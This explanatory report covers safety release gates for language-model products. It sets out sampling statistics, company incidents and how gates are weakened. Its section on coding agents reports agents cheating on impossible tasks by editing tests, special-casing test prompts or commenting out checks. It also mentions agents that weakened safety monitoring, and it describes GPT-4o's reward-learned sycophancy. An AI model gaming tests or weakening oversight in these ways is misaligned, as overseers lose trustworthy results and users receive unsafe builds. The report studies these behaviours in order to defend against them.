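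The altered-sorting build in the IT dataset is weak evidence that the gate can catch small changes, because its result differs from the baseline by one violation, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about half the time. Three runs of an unchanged prompt, each on 200 IT tickets, gave policy scores of 96.5%, 94.0% and 96.5%. That 2.5-point spread is wider than the 1.8-point drop in the build that failed the gate. The paper doesn't give the gate's thresholds, and success at the whole task also fell by about three points, so the extra violation may not have triggered the failure. If it did, an unchanged build with the baseline's failure rate would fail the same gate about 37% of the time.

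All four damaged builds failed, but a gate that blocked every build would have given the same result. The experiment needed to run an undamaged build through the gate several times as a control.

#### Small faults in a large suite

In *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) tested a gate on a working agent that takes food and drink orders. They divided its ordinary code into components, such as the allergen blocklist, the price check and the rule for when to escalate. Each component has its own group of tests, which run without calling a language model. All 238 baseline tests pass on a sound build, and the gate blocks any code change that lowers a group's pass rate.

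The researchers broke seven components one at a time. For six of the faults, the pass rate of the whole suite fell by only 1.7 to 5.9 points, while the rate in the matching group fell by 25 to 91 points. The seventh fault was in a component that many others depend on, and it reduced the overall rate by 26.5 points.

A 95% threshold on the whole suite would have let three of the six smaller faults through. One of them stopped the agent from escalating any case, which halved the pass rate in that component's group but left the overall rate at 95.4%. Another fault, which disabled the agent's defensive scan, would have been blocked by a margin of one test. The design partly explains this result, because the researchers wrote each group to test one component. They also chose the faults themselves and left the safety code intact. Still, the same arithmetic applies to a safety suite with a few severe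 tests among hundreds of easy ones.

One release gate for a language-model agent avoids random variation by testing only the parts of the product that always give the same output. It can test rules that ordinary code enforces, such as requiring a person's approval for a refund, but not whether the language model will refuse a harmful request. The 225 component tests run together in about 2.4 seconds, while one live conversation with the agent takes a median of 73 seconds. A team could therefore run the component tests on every edit and the model tests on fewer builds.

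The researchers also discovered a mistake in their experiment, but only after they ran the unchanged baseline build twice and got different results. Orders placed in one run had been staying in memory and causing tests to fail in the next.

#### Making the damage realistic

Seeded regressions are most useful in several sizes. A team could take a prompt that always makes the model break a rule and use it in a random 2% of trials, which adds about two percentage points to the failure rate of an otherwise safe build. By repeating this at 0%, 1%, 2% and 5%, with many gate runs at each level, the team could trace the gate's operating characteristic curve from real results. The runs at 0% would measure false alarms.

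This method tests the trial count, the judge and the pass rule together, but not whether the suite covers the right harms. Real regressions often affect only one kind of request, so the team should also introduce realistic mistakes, such as deleting one instruction or switching to an older model. Someone who didn't write the tests should choose these mistakes.

### How companies use gates

Dropbox uses some checks on Dash, its workplace search assistant, to block code changes and others only for monitoring. *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) describes the process. About 150 standard queries run on each proposed change, and results arrive within ten minutes. An answer without a citation blocks the change, as does missing a numerical limit, such as a response time of five seconds for 95% of queries. Scores for tone and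 formatting go to a dashboard and do not block changes.

A larger suite with stricter thresholds runs before release, and the company scores a sample of live traffic afterwards. Engineers also review 5% to 10% of the regression suite by hand for each release. Kulkarni and colleagues were surprised by how many regressions came from prompt edits rather than model changes. Changing a single word was sometimes enough to ruin citation accuracy. They report that the gate now catches problems that used to reach the pre-release stage, but they do not say how many problems it catches or misses, or how many false alarms it raises. The hard checks they name concern citations and sources, so their account is better evidence that teams can run such a gate routinely than that it prevents harm.

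Airbnb found that its judge was too noisy for the changes it wanted to measure. Saberidokht reports in *From weeks to a day* that the judge's scores shifted by about 1% between runs on the same data, while real improvements were often only 1% to 3%. More than half of the outputs from competing versions were identical, so the company began storing the judge's score for each output and reusing it when that output reappeared.

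Reusing scores makes comparisons fairer, because two builds that give the same answer always get the same score. But if the judge wrongly labels an unsafe answer safe the first time, the mistake stays in every later result. Reuse is therefore better for comparing a build with its baseline than for estimating an absolute failure rate. It can also keep a score identical from run to run without a new measurement, so teams that store results should record which ones are fresh.

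For small fixes to a model, Airbnb checks for regressions in areas that experts have reviewed and sends uncertain outputs to people. It then releases the fix to a small share of traffic (a canary release) and rolls it back automatically if something goes wrong. The canary release limits the harm from a false pass, which matters when the gate can't detect small changes reliably.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

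On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's automated test results generally looked good before the launch. An A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version, suggested that people liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and hadn't asked the testers to look for it. The company decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' doubts.

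More trials of the existing tests wouldn't have solved this problem, because none of them measured the behaviour. The A/B test was also a poor safeguard, because the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI uses the same kind of rating to judge its A/B tests. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people could therefore do well in both training and the A/B test.

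At the time, the safety tests that could block a launch focused mainly on harm by malicious users. OpenAI was also developing tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. Afterwards, it said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B results were good and the only evidence of a problem was an indirect measure or testers' judgement. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned an optional early trial for some updates.

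OpenAI's new rule lets people stop a build that passes every automated test. The automated gate can then remain strict about known harms while testers look for unfamiliar ones. OpenAI doesn't say how strong a tester's objection must be or who settles a disagreement, and the rule's effect will depend heavily on both.

### A prompt change that weeks of testing missed

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a similar gap in a coding product. To shorten Claude Code's replies, engineers added a system prompt line limiting final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. After several weeks of testing with "no regressions in the set of evaluations we ran", the company released the change on April 16.

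While investigating user complaints, Anthropic engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 20. A drop on two models is less likely to be chance than a drop on one, though Anthropic doesn't give the number of trials. The drop was in coding quality, not safety, but a small gate can easily miss a drop of about that size.

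A separate bug made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour. It got past code reviews, automated tests and internal use, partly because few test sessions sat idle for that long. Finding the cause took over a week. A safety suite made of short, fresh conversations would also miss failures that occur only in old sessions, such as an agent forgetting a restriction.

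Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and measures the effect of individual lines. These controls take longer than a quick gate, so the company reserves the slowest ones, a longer trial period and a gradual release, for changes that might reduce the model's intelligence.

### Whether test scores predict behaviour after release

A gate can prevent harm only if its scores are related to what happens in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) examined this relationship at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, comparing predictions from pre-release tests with measurements from ChatGPT after several GPT-5-series releases. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations.

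OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes two ways of predicting how a new model will behave. The first uses "challenging prompts", real requests that had previously led a model to misbehave. The paper says OpenAI uses these tests in launch decisions. The second replays a random sample of recent conversations. The researchers removed the old model's last response, had the new model write a replacement and counted how often the new model misbehaved.

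When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, results on the challenging prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, which is close to chance. Results on the replayed conversations did so 92% of the time. These percentages are imprecise because they come from at most 27 comparisons (nine types of content over three releases), but they give reason not to assume that a better score on challenging prompts means fewer failures in ordinary use.

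Replaying conversations was much less reliable for exact rates. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, but the worst was 21 times too low. That prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4 and later measured 35.2. For that release, the method was no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The researchers attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, especially in how tools behaved.

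A team with enough traffic could use replayed conversations to estimate ordinary failure rates and reserve difficult prompts for testing rare, severe harms. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A random sample of past conversations may also contain few attacks, so it can't replace injection-resistance tests.

### The study that nobody has published

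These accounts cannot show how many incidents a gate prevents. Customers never use a build that a gate blocks, so nobody learns whether it would have caused harm. A month without reported incidents after a release may mean that the gate worked, that the build was safe anyway or that nobody noticed the failures. The published cases are also unrepresentative, because OpenAI and Anthropic explained their failures after users had noticed them, while a team whose gate stops a bad build has little reason to write about it.

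Comparing companies with and without release gates wouldn't settle whether gates reduce incidents. A company that builds a careful gate probably also reviews its code more thoroughly, limits what its agents can do and monitors its products more closely. Any of these habits could explain a lower incident rate. Closer monitoring could also increase the number of incidents it records, because it would find more of them.

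A better study would compare similar releases from the same teams and randomly choose which ones the gate could block. The gate would still evaluate the rest and record its verdict, but only as advice. Everyone would use the same definition of an incident, and reviewers who didn't know which releases the gate could block would search equally hard for incidents in both groups. To limit the danger, teams could include only low-risk changes, release them to a small share of users at first, and exclude any build with a confirmed severe failure.

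If 5% of ungated releases led to an incident and a gate halved that rate, a study would need about 710 gated and 710 ungated releases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Maiorano's case study covered just over 20 releases. To get enough data, several large companies would have to pool their records, or one company would have to count smaller, more frequent failures, such as unsafe responses in a random sample of traffic.

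A single team can still learn from its own records by saving the gate's score for every build it releases, measuring the failure rate in use and checking whether builds with worse scores fail more often. That comparison leaves out blocked builds, but the team can replay recent conversations on some of them without exposing customers. If the scores are unrelated to behaviour in use, the team should change the tests before it adjusts the threshold.

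## How gates are weakened and what prevents it

When a gate blocks a build, developers can fix the build or change the gate. Changing the gate is often quicker, because the pass threshold, the test prompts and the judge's instructions are usually files in the same codebase as the product. Developers may also have good reason to suspect the gate, since many of the failures it reports are false alarms.

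*Pop Quiz*, Craig's exam-style exercise for AI developers, describes an invented gate that scores 400 examples on every proposed change and has blocked four changes in two months. Three of the four passed on a rerun with no change to the code. The exercise rejects several tempting responses, including lowering the threshold, retrying automatically and turning the gate into a warning. All three would stop complaints about the gate but let more bad builds through.

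### What each change does to the odds

The gate with 100 trials and five allowed failures passes a build with a 10% failure rate about 6% of the time. The table shows how often such a build passes after a single change to the gate.

| Change | Example | Chance that the build passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Five failures allowed in 100 trials | 6% |
| Lowering the threshold | Eight failures allowed | 32% |
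| Adding retries | Each failed trial gets one retry, and a safe response counts as a pass | 99.9% |
| Quarantining tests | Ten of the 20 hardest prompts no longer count | 62% |
| Rewriting hard tests | Easy prompts replace ten of the 20 hardest | 62% |
| Changing the judge | The new judge misses 40% of unsafe responses | 44% |
| Granting overrides | A manager releases one blocked build in four | 29% |
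| Making the gate advisory | Engineers release the build whatever the result | 100% |

The rows on quarantining and rewriting assume that 20 prompts cause all the failures and that each of these prompts fails half the time. The unchanged gate would pass a build like this only 2% of the time. The other rows assume that every prompt fails 10% of the time.

Some of these changes are easier to notice than others. Anyone who reads the settings can see a lower threshold. But if a team quarantines ten of the 20 hard prompts, the reported failure rate falls from 10% to about 5.6%, while customers get as many unsafe responses as before. Rewriting those ten prompts instead lowers the reported rate to 5% without changing the number of tests.

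Small changes to a gate add up. Suppose the team allows eight failures and also permits one full rerun. The gate then blocks a bad build only if it fails both times, so the build passes 1 − 0.68² ≈ 54% of the time. The team gains little, because a build with a 2% failure rate already passed the original gate 98% of the time. Out of 100 builds of each kind, the two changes let through about 48 more bad builds and fewer than two more good ones.

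A gate can also weaken without anyone editing it. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (2026) examined a pipeline that skipped its runtime checks on builds it classified as unsafe to probe. Across four runs, the pipeline skipped checks on 144 of 895 broken builds but on only 1 of 972 acceptable ones. It recorded each skipped check as having found no problem, so some of the worst builds had the cleanest results. The four runs may have shared some builds, but the pattern was the same in each.

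### How small declines become normal

Some gates compare each build with a baseline. A team can weaken such a gate without changing the threshold by resetting the baseline after every release.

Suppose a product starts with a failure rate of 1%, and the gate allows each release's failure rate to be up to one percentage point higher than the previous release's. If each of the next ten releases is 0.9 points worse than the one before, all ten pass and the failure rate reaches 10%. A gate that compared each release with the original version would block the second release, which is 1.8 points worse than the original.

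This example assumes that the gate measures failure rates exactly. A real gate might run 1,000 new trials on each build and block a release only when there is evidence at the 95% level that the drop exceeds one point. With a moving baseline, each release would pass about 96% of the time, and all ten would pass about two times in three. With the original version as a fixed baseline, the same rule would block the third release about 81% of the time and the fourth about 97%. Running more trials against a moving baseline wouldn't help, because no single release drops by more than the gate allows.

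Moving baselines are a standard option in ordinary software testing. Codecov, for example, measures test coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run. Its *commit status* documentation describes an "auto" setting that compares each change with the version it builds on, and a second setting that permits a drop of a chosen size. Codecov's *common recipe list* suggests that teams with flaky tests allow a 10% drop. Three changes in a row could then each remove nearly that much coverage and pass. Codecov also supports a fixed target, such as 80%, which would stop the decline.

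Craig's exercise recommends comparing a change with the current version over repeated runs. This helps reduce false alarms, but it allows slow decline unless the team also sets a fixed limit.

#### Normalization of deviance

People's judgement of what is acceptable can shift in the same way. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. She used the term "the normalization of deviance" for the process by which an organisation gradually comes to accept departures from its own standards.

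According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers knew that the O-rings, the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters, had a problem. They made repeated fixes, the shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Before Challenger's last flight, the booster manufacturer's engineers advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36°F.

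Vaughan found from the records that NASA had consistently followed its decision procedure, although she had expected to find managers breaking rules. According to *The Normalization of Deviance* (University of Chicago Press), NASA reviewed each new instance of damage and redefined it as an acceptable risk. A software team could weaken a release gate in the same way, through a series of properly approved threshold changes, so requiring approval isn't enough if reviewers look only at the latest change.

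A run of good luck makes this more likely. If each release has a 2% chance of causing a serious incident, a team has about a 62% chance of getting through 24 releases without one. By then the weaker gate will seem safe. Vaughan's work is a detailed study of one organisation, so it is good evidence of how standards can slip, but it can't show how often this happens in software teams.

### How often developers bypass ordinary tests

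The best evidence on how often developers weaken tests comes from conventional software. *How Disabled Tests Manifest in Test Maintainability Challenges?* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2021) traced disabled tests through five years of changes to 15 large open-source Java systems and found 3,111 changes that disabled a test. These were about as common as routine edits such as renaming a test.

The researchers followed 3,017 disabled tests until the end of the study period. By then, developers had re-enabled 30% and deleted 28%, and 41% were still disabled. Developers typically re-enabled tests within about six weeks, while the tests still disabled had typically been off for more than two years. Some of these may have been re-enabled after the study ended, but most had been off too long for that to be likely.

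Kim and colleagues also read the history of 349 disabled tests to find out why developers had disabled them. About 40% of the tests had been failing, but many of these were disabled only while someone fixed a bug, so the figure doesn't measure how often developers were hiding faults. The flaky tests are the most relevant to safety gates, because intermittent failure is normal in a safety suite. Developers had disabled 42 tests for flakiness and later restored only seven. The sample is small, but it suggests that quarantine without a deadline is often permanent.

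Developers also override checks that are still enabled. *Running a Red Light* (Sterk, Wessel and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 278 software engineers whose projects used Codecov. More than 80% said they at least sometimes ignored a failing coverage check. The most common reasons were that the drop in coverage was trivial, the code was hard to test, something unrelated had caused the failure, and the change was urgent.

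Developers could have all of those reasons for ignoring a safety gate, but the 80% probably overstates how often they would ignore one. Low coverage means only that tests haven't run some of the code, whereas a failed safety trial may include a harmful response. The survey also counts anyone who ignores a check "sometimes", so it doesn't measure the share of failures that people ignore.

*Continuous Integration Theater* (Felidré et al., 2019), another well-known study, is less informative about gates. It examined 1,270 open-source projects for signs that teams used continuous integration tools without following the practices. In 85% of projects, at least one build had stayed broken for more than four days. A single slow repair is weak evidence of bad practice, and the developers may have been on holiday. The study also reports that 60% of projects committed code too rarely, but it defined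 "too rarely" as below the sample average, so a large share was bound to fall short. Neither figure shows that a team changed a gate to get a build through.

*The Effects of Continuous Integration on Software Development* (2021), a review of earlier research, provides more direct evidence. It describes a survey of 124 developers and an analysis of 36 projects that found skipping failing tests was one of four bad practices in real use. Together with the disabled-test study, this is strong evidence that developers bypass inconvenient tests in ordinary software. Counting how often this happens with safety gates on language-model products would require access to companies' private records.

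### Coding agents that change tests

Coding agents now write much of the software that gates check, and an agent told to make the tests pass can do so by changing the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this kind of cheating by giving agents tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification. For example, a test might require a function to report that 7 is not a prime number. The instructions told agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so they could pass only by breaking the instructions.

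GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time on tasks from real software projects with one altered test result, and 2.9% of the time on short programming problems. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, such as adding code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

Newer models have been tested only on the short problems. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 on 2.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%. All three cheated by writing special cases into their solutions, and none left an edited test behind. The equivalent in a safety suite would be adding the suite's exact prompts to a list of requests to refuse. The release would pass the gate, but a customer who worded a request differently could still get an unsafe answer.

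Impossible tasks show what an agent may do when it has no honest way to pass, a situation that is rare in normal work. For *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI searched the logs of ordinary agent evaluations for cheating. They report that agents succeeded by commenting out checks in at least 0.2% of the logs for one coding benchmark, though the search may have missed some cases.

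A much larger study of real projects is somewhat reassuring. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 114,134 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 391 Java projects. Within the same project and for changes of similar size, the odds of deleting a test were 23% to 49% lower when an agent had taken part, and the odds of modifying one were 24% to 30% lower. The study covers only changes that developers merged, so reviewers may already have rejected the worst edits. It also counts all deletions and modifications, whether or not they weakened the tests.

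Agents can weaken a test suite without editing it. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents were good at repairing failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed but no longer checked the updated behaviour. An agent that responds only to failures has no reason to look at these tests.

#### Changes to the pipeline itself

AI agents rarely edit the settings that decide which checks run. Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, found that 7,817 of 711,923 file changes by agents, or about 1.1%, were to these settings. About 7% of the agents' pull requests included at least one such change. The study doesn't record whether these changes weakened any checks.

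Human review of changes that could weaken a gate is patchy. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) examined agents' pull requests from mid-2025 that changed both a product's code and its infrastructure, which includes test pipelines. Between 43% and 56% of the merged pull requests had no outside review, and half of the unreviewed ones were merged within about half an hour. The person who gave the agent its task may have read the change first, and many of these edits had nothing to do with tests. A weakened gate could easily get through under these conditions, but the figures don't measure how often this happens.

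In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its own agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

### Telling a repair from a weaker gate

The same kind of change to a gate, such as deleting a test, can be a repair or a way around it. Some tests are wrong, and a team that never changes its gate will keep blocking good builds because of them. Bhatta, Kendemah and Jha collected 24,431 deleted tests from seven open-source Java projects, and argue that developers should remove obsolete and redundant tests because they make testing more expensive. A safety suite might, for example, still contain attacks on a refund tool that the product no longer has.

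| Change | A good reason | A bad reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering the threshold | Calculations show that it blocks too many acceptable builds | The latest build narrowly missed it |
| Adding retries | The server returned an error, so the trial gave no result | The response was unsafe |
| Quarantining a test | The test is broken and someone is fixing it | It fails now and then, and nobody knows why |
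| Rewriting a test | The request is harmless, so the build is right to answer it | The build keeps failing it |
| Changing the judge | The new judge agrees better with people on safe and unsafe responses | The new judge flags fewer responses |
| Resetting the baseline | The suite has changed, so old scores no longer compare | The product has become less safe |
| Granting an override | The version customers have now is more dangerous | A launch date is close |
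| Making the gate advisory | The test is new and the team is still measuring its error rates | Developers are tired of red results |

Replacing a short run that allows no failures with a longer one that allows a few can look lenient but leave the gate just as strict. Reviewers should therefore ask how a change affects the chance of passing an unacceptable build, not just whether it allows more failures.

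When a team changes a test or a judge, it can review the evidence without knowing which verdict would help the build. For example, a reviewer can decide whether a prompt is harmful before seeing how any build answered it. The reviewer should also check some tests that passed, because if people look for mistakes only among the failures, every correction will make the build look safer. Teams should be especially careful about quarantining tests that fail intermittently, because the Firefox crash reports suggest that an intermittent failure can be a sign of a real fault.

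Overrides can protect customers when the current product is worse than its replacement. Suppose the live version has a failure rate of 12% and an urgent fix reduces it to 7%. The gate with 100 trials and five allowed failures would block the fix about 71% of the time, leaving customers on the more dangerous version. The better decision is to release the fix, record that it doesn't meet the standard and keep working on it. The team could instead switch off the affected feature until a build passes.

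### Safeguards

Few of these safeguards have direct experimental support. Most of that support comes from Zhong and colleagues, who measured several ways to stop agents from cheating on tests. Making the tests read-only prevented edits and worked best on models that cheated mainly by editing, but agents could still write code that handled the tests as special cases. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer legitimate tasks. When agents could stop and ask a person for help, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of tasks fell from 54% to 9%, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. A team can combine these methods by giving agents read-only access to part of the safety suite, hiding the rest, and letting them report tests that seem wrong.

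#### Rules set before the result

The team should write down the threshold, the number of trials, the prompts, the judge and the rerun rule before it tests a build. Ghosh enforced a similar rule in software. Before each paid study, the researcher registered the rules, code and prompts with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. The software would not start if a fingerprint didn't match. Several of the predictions were wrong, and the paper reports them as failures.

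A team can allow changes to a release gate's threshold but apply them only from the next build. A developer then can't rescue a blocked build by changing the threshold it missed.

The EU AI Act will make setting thresholds in advance a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 9(8), reproduced in *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, requires developers to test these systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before putting them on the market. Probabilistic thresholds suit systems whose results vary from run to run. But the developer chooses the threshold, so a lenient one could satisfy the article's wording if it were appropriate to the system's purpose.

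The duty was due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on July 27, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. It also allows the European Commission to limit some of them, including Article 9, for certain products where other EU safety law gives equal or better protection. Many ordinary chatbots and customer-support agents are not high-risk systems under the Act, so Article 9(8) won't cover them.

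#### A baseline that stays put

A team can compare each build with both the previous release and a fixed baseline. Comparing with the previous release is better for finding which change caused a sudden drop, and comparing with the fixed baseline reveals slow decline. If the suite or the judge changes, the team may be unable to rerun the baseline build because a provider has retired the model that build used, so the gate also needs an absolute limit on the failure rate.

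#### Separate approval for gate changes

A change to the gate is easy to miss among routine edits. *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) found that developers modify 7.3% of pipeline configuration files each week. Soualhi and Suleiman recommend access controls based on a file's location. With these, a team could let an agent edit the product freely but require a named person to approve any change to the folder containing the tests, thresholds and judge.

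Soualhi and Suleiman also warn of circular verification, where one pull request changes both the product and the checks meant to test it. To prevent this, the server can run the last approved version of the gate on the new build instead of any version in the pull request. The approval rule must also cover settings outside the tests. In Codecov, for example, one line of configuration turns a blocking check into an advisory one.

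#### Deadlines and records

Quarantine needs an owner and an expiry date. Under the software company GitLab's *Flaky tests* policy, the responsible team has 24 hours to fix a file of flaky tests that is blocking other developers. After that, GitLab treats the problem as a production incident and requires a formal review. Such a short deadline puts strong pressure on developers to act, but it may also tempt them to make the test easier, so a second person should check the fix.

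Safety suites can use a stricter rule that counts every quarantined test as a failure. In the example with 20 hard prompts and five allowed failures, quarantining ten would then block the build. Developers could still quarantine one or two broken tests, but they couldn't use quarantine to get a bad build through.

Teams should record who approved each override, the gate's result, the reason and any later incident. Requiring a reason is a weak control on its own. For example, SonarSource's automated rule *JUnit4 @Ignored and JUnit5 @Disabled annotations should be used to disable tests* flags a disabled test that has no comment explaining why, but a developer can satisfy it with almost any comment. The record is more useful when someone reviews all the overrides together. If a team overrides a quarter of all blocks, either the gate raises too many false alarms or the team is accepting risks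 it said it would not accept.

#### Seeded failures

Teams can also use the deliberately damaged builds they tried out a gate with to check whether it has since become weaker. Suppose a team regularly runs a build with a 10% failure rate through the gate, with 100 trials each time. Two passes in five attempts would be a warning sign, because that would happen only about 3% of the time under the original rules. If someone had raised the limit to eight failures and allowed a full rerun, it would happen about 86% of the time.

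The check works even if nobody knows which setting changed, and it can reveal the combined effect of several changes that each looked harmless. The damaged build must go through the same reruns, quarantine rules and overrides as any other build, and the people who grant overrides shouldn't know which build it is. It should also fail on every kind of harm in the suite, because a build that fails only on phishing requests won't reveal that someone has quarantined the tests for hidden refund instructions.

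## Setting the threshold and the number of trials from costs

Acceptance-sampling plans commonly allow a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of a false pass. *Attribute Sampling Plans* suggests lowering either risk when the corresponding mistake is expensive. A team can also derive both risks from what each mistake would cost it.

### The expected cost of a gate

The average cost of putting one build through a gate is

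C = n·t + (1 − π)·α·F + π·β·M.

Here *n* is the number of trials, *t* is the cost of each trial, and π is the share of builds that are bad. The gate blocks a good build with probability α, and each such false alarm costs F. It passes a bad build with probability β, and each such false pass costs M. The formula leaves out the cost of fixing a bad build that the gate blocks, because the team would have to fix it anyway.

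*The Art of Testing Less without Sacrificing Quality* (Herzig, Greiler and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar calculation used at Microsoft to decide whether each planned test was worth running. Running a test costs $0.03 a minute for the machine, plus the probability of a false alarm times $9.60 for an engineer to inspect it. Skipping the test costs the probability that it would have found a defect times $4.20 per hour of delay for each affected engineer. Suppose a ten-minute test raises a false alarm 4% of the time and finds a defect 7% of the time, and a missed defect would hold up 100 engineers for five hours. The expected cost is about $0.68 for running the test and $147 for skipping it.

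The researchers replayed more than 37 million past test runs from Windows, Office and Dynamics. Their rule would have skipped between 35% and just over 50% of them. Skipping those runs would have let 0.2% of defects in Windows, 8.7% in Office and 13.4% in Dynamics get past at least one test that would have caught them. Microsoft could tolerate this because every test still had to run at least once before the product shipped, so a later run would catch the defect.

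A safety team shouldn't copy the whole rule, because it assigns no cost to skipping a test that has never found a defect and so would drop tests for rare, severe harms. The $4.20 figure also covers only engineers' time, whereas a false pass at the last gate lets a defect reach customers.

### What a red result means

The share of bad builds largely determines how far developers can trust a red result. Suppose 5% of builds are bad, and the gate catches 80% of them but also blocks 10% of good builds. Out of 1,000 builds, it blocks 40 of the 50 bad ones and 95 of the 950 good ones, so about 30% of the 135 red results come from bad builds. If the gate blocked 1% of good builds instead, it would block nine or ten of them, and about 81% of red results would come from bad builds.

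Catching more bad builds helps much less than reducing false alarms. If a gate caught all 50 bad builds but had a 10% false-alarm rate, only 34% of the builds it blocked would be bad.

Red results also become less reliable as developers produce fewer bad builds. If only 1% of builds are bad, the original gate blocks eight bad builds for every 99 good ones, so fewer than 8% of the builds it blocks are bad. A careful team therefore needs a lower false-alarm rate than a careless one to keep its developers from dismissing failures.

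### A worked design

Suppose a team developing a customer-support agent merges 20 changes a day and releases once a week, so each release contains about 100 changes. The team accepts a 0.1% failure rate on its safety suite and considers 1% unacceptable.

| Input | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that raise the failure rate to 10% | 1 in 200 | Assumed |
| Changes that raise it to 1% | 1 in 1,000 | Assumed |
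| One trial | $0.03 | Bhardwaj's experiments |
| Safe responses that the judge wrongly flags | 2% | Assumed |
| A person checking one flag | $5.67 | Average investigation at CQSE |
| False alarm at a merge | $50 | Assumed, 20 minutes at $150 an hour |
| Blocked release | $2,000 | Assumed |
| Bad build released to customers | $50,000 | Assumed, then varied |

#### At each merge

The merge gate is meant to catch only large regressions, such as a deleted safety instruction. It runs 50 trials and blocks the change if two or more are unsafe. A change with a 10% failure rate passes 3.4% of the time, and the gate blocks a good change 0.12% of the time. If the gate allowed no failures, it would block 4.9% of good changes, and only about 9% of the changes it blocked would be real regressions. Allowing one failure raises that share to about 80%.

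Ordinary code should be able to decide whether each of the 50 tests passed, for example by searching the agent's log for a refund. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of safe responses would flag at least one on 64% of merges, and someone would have to check each flag before the developer could continue.

The merge gate costs $1.50 per merge in trials and about 40 cents in expected mistakes. Without it, large regressions would cost about $8 per merge in blocked releases. The merge gate catches only about 9% of changes that raise the failure rate to 1%, so the release gate has to catch the rest.

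#### At each release

With 100 changes in a release and one change in 1,000 causing a smaller regression, about 10% of release candidates are bad. These trials need a judge because they include refusal tests. Checking the judge's false flags adds about 11 cents (2% of $5.67) to the three-cent price of a trial. The judge call costs very little. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026) puts one inexpensive language-model reviewer at $72 per million requests. A team could therefore save money with a more accurate judge even if each call cost far more.

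The table gives the average cost per release for several numbers of trials and three costs of a false pass. The number in brackets is how many failures the gate should allow to minimize that cost.

| Trials | False pass costs $5,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, release everything | $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| 500 | $159 (2) | $433 (1) | $1,109 (0) |
| 1,000 | $164 (4) | $228 (3) | $422 (2) |
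| 1,500 | $220 (6) | $237 (5) | $290 (4) |
| 2,000 | $288 (8) | $293 (7) | $307 (6) |

The best number of trials only triples, from 500 to 1,500, when the cost of a false pass rises a hundredfold, because the chance of a false pass falls roughly exponentially with more trials. A team that doesn't know whether a false pass costs $50,000 or $500,000 can choose 1,500 trials. This choice costs $9 more than the cheapest listed option if a false pass costs $50,000, and it is the cheapest option if a false pass costs $500,000.

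Kaur uses the same costs to derive a rule for how many failures to allow. The expected cost of releasing a build is M times the chance that it is bad, and the expected cost of blocking it is F times the chance that it is good. The team should release only if the odds that the build is bad are at most F/M, which is 1 to 25 in this example. The odds start at 1 to 9 because 10% of candidates are bad. After 1,500 trials, they are about 1 to 68 with five failures, so the team should release the build, and about 1 to 7 with six, so the team should block it.

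Each extra failure multiplies the odds that the build is unacceptable by about ten, the ratio of the unacceptable failure rate to the acceptable one. So if a false pass costs ten times as much, the team should allow one fewer failure. If a false pass costs $500,000, even 300 trials without a failure would be too little evidence to release the build, and the team would need 368.

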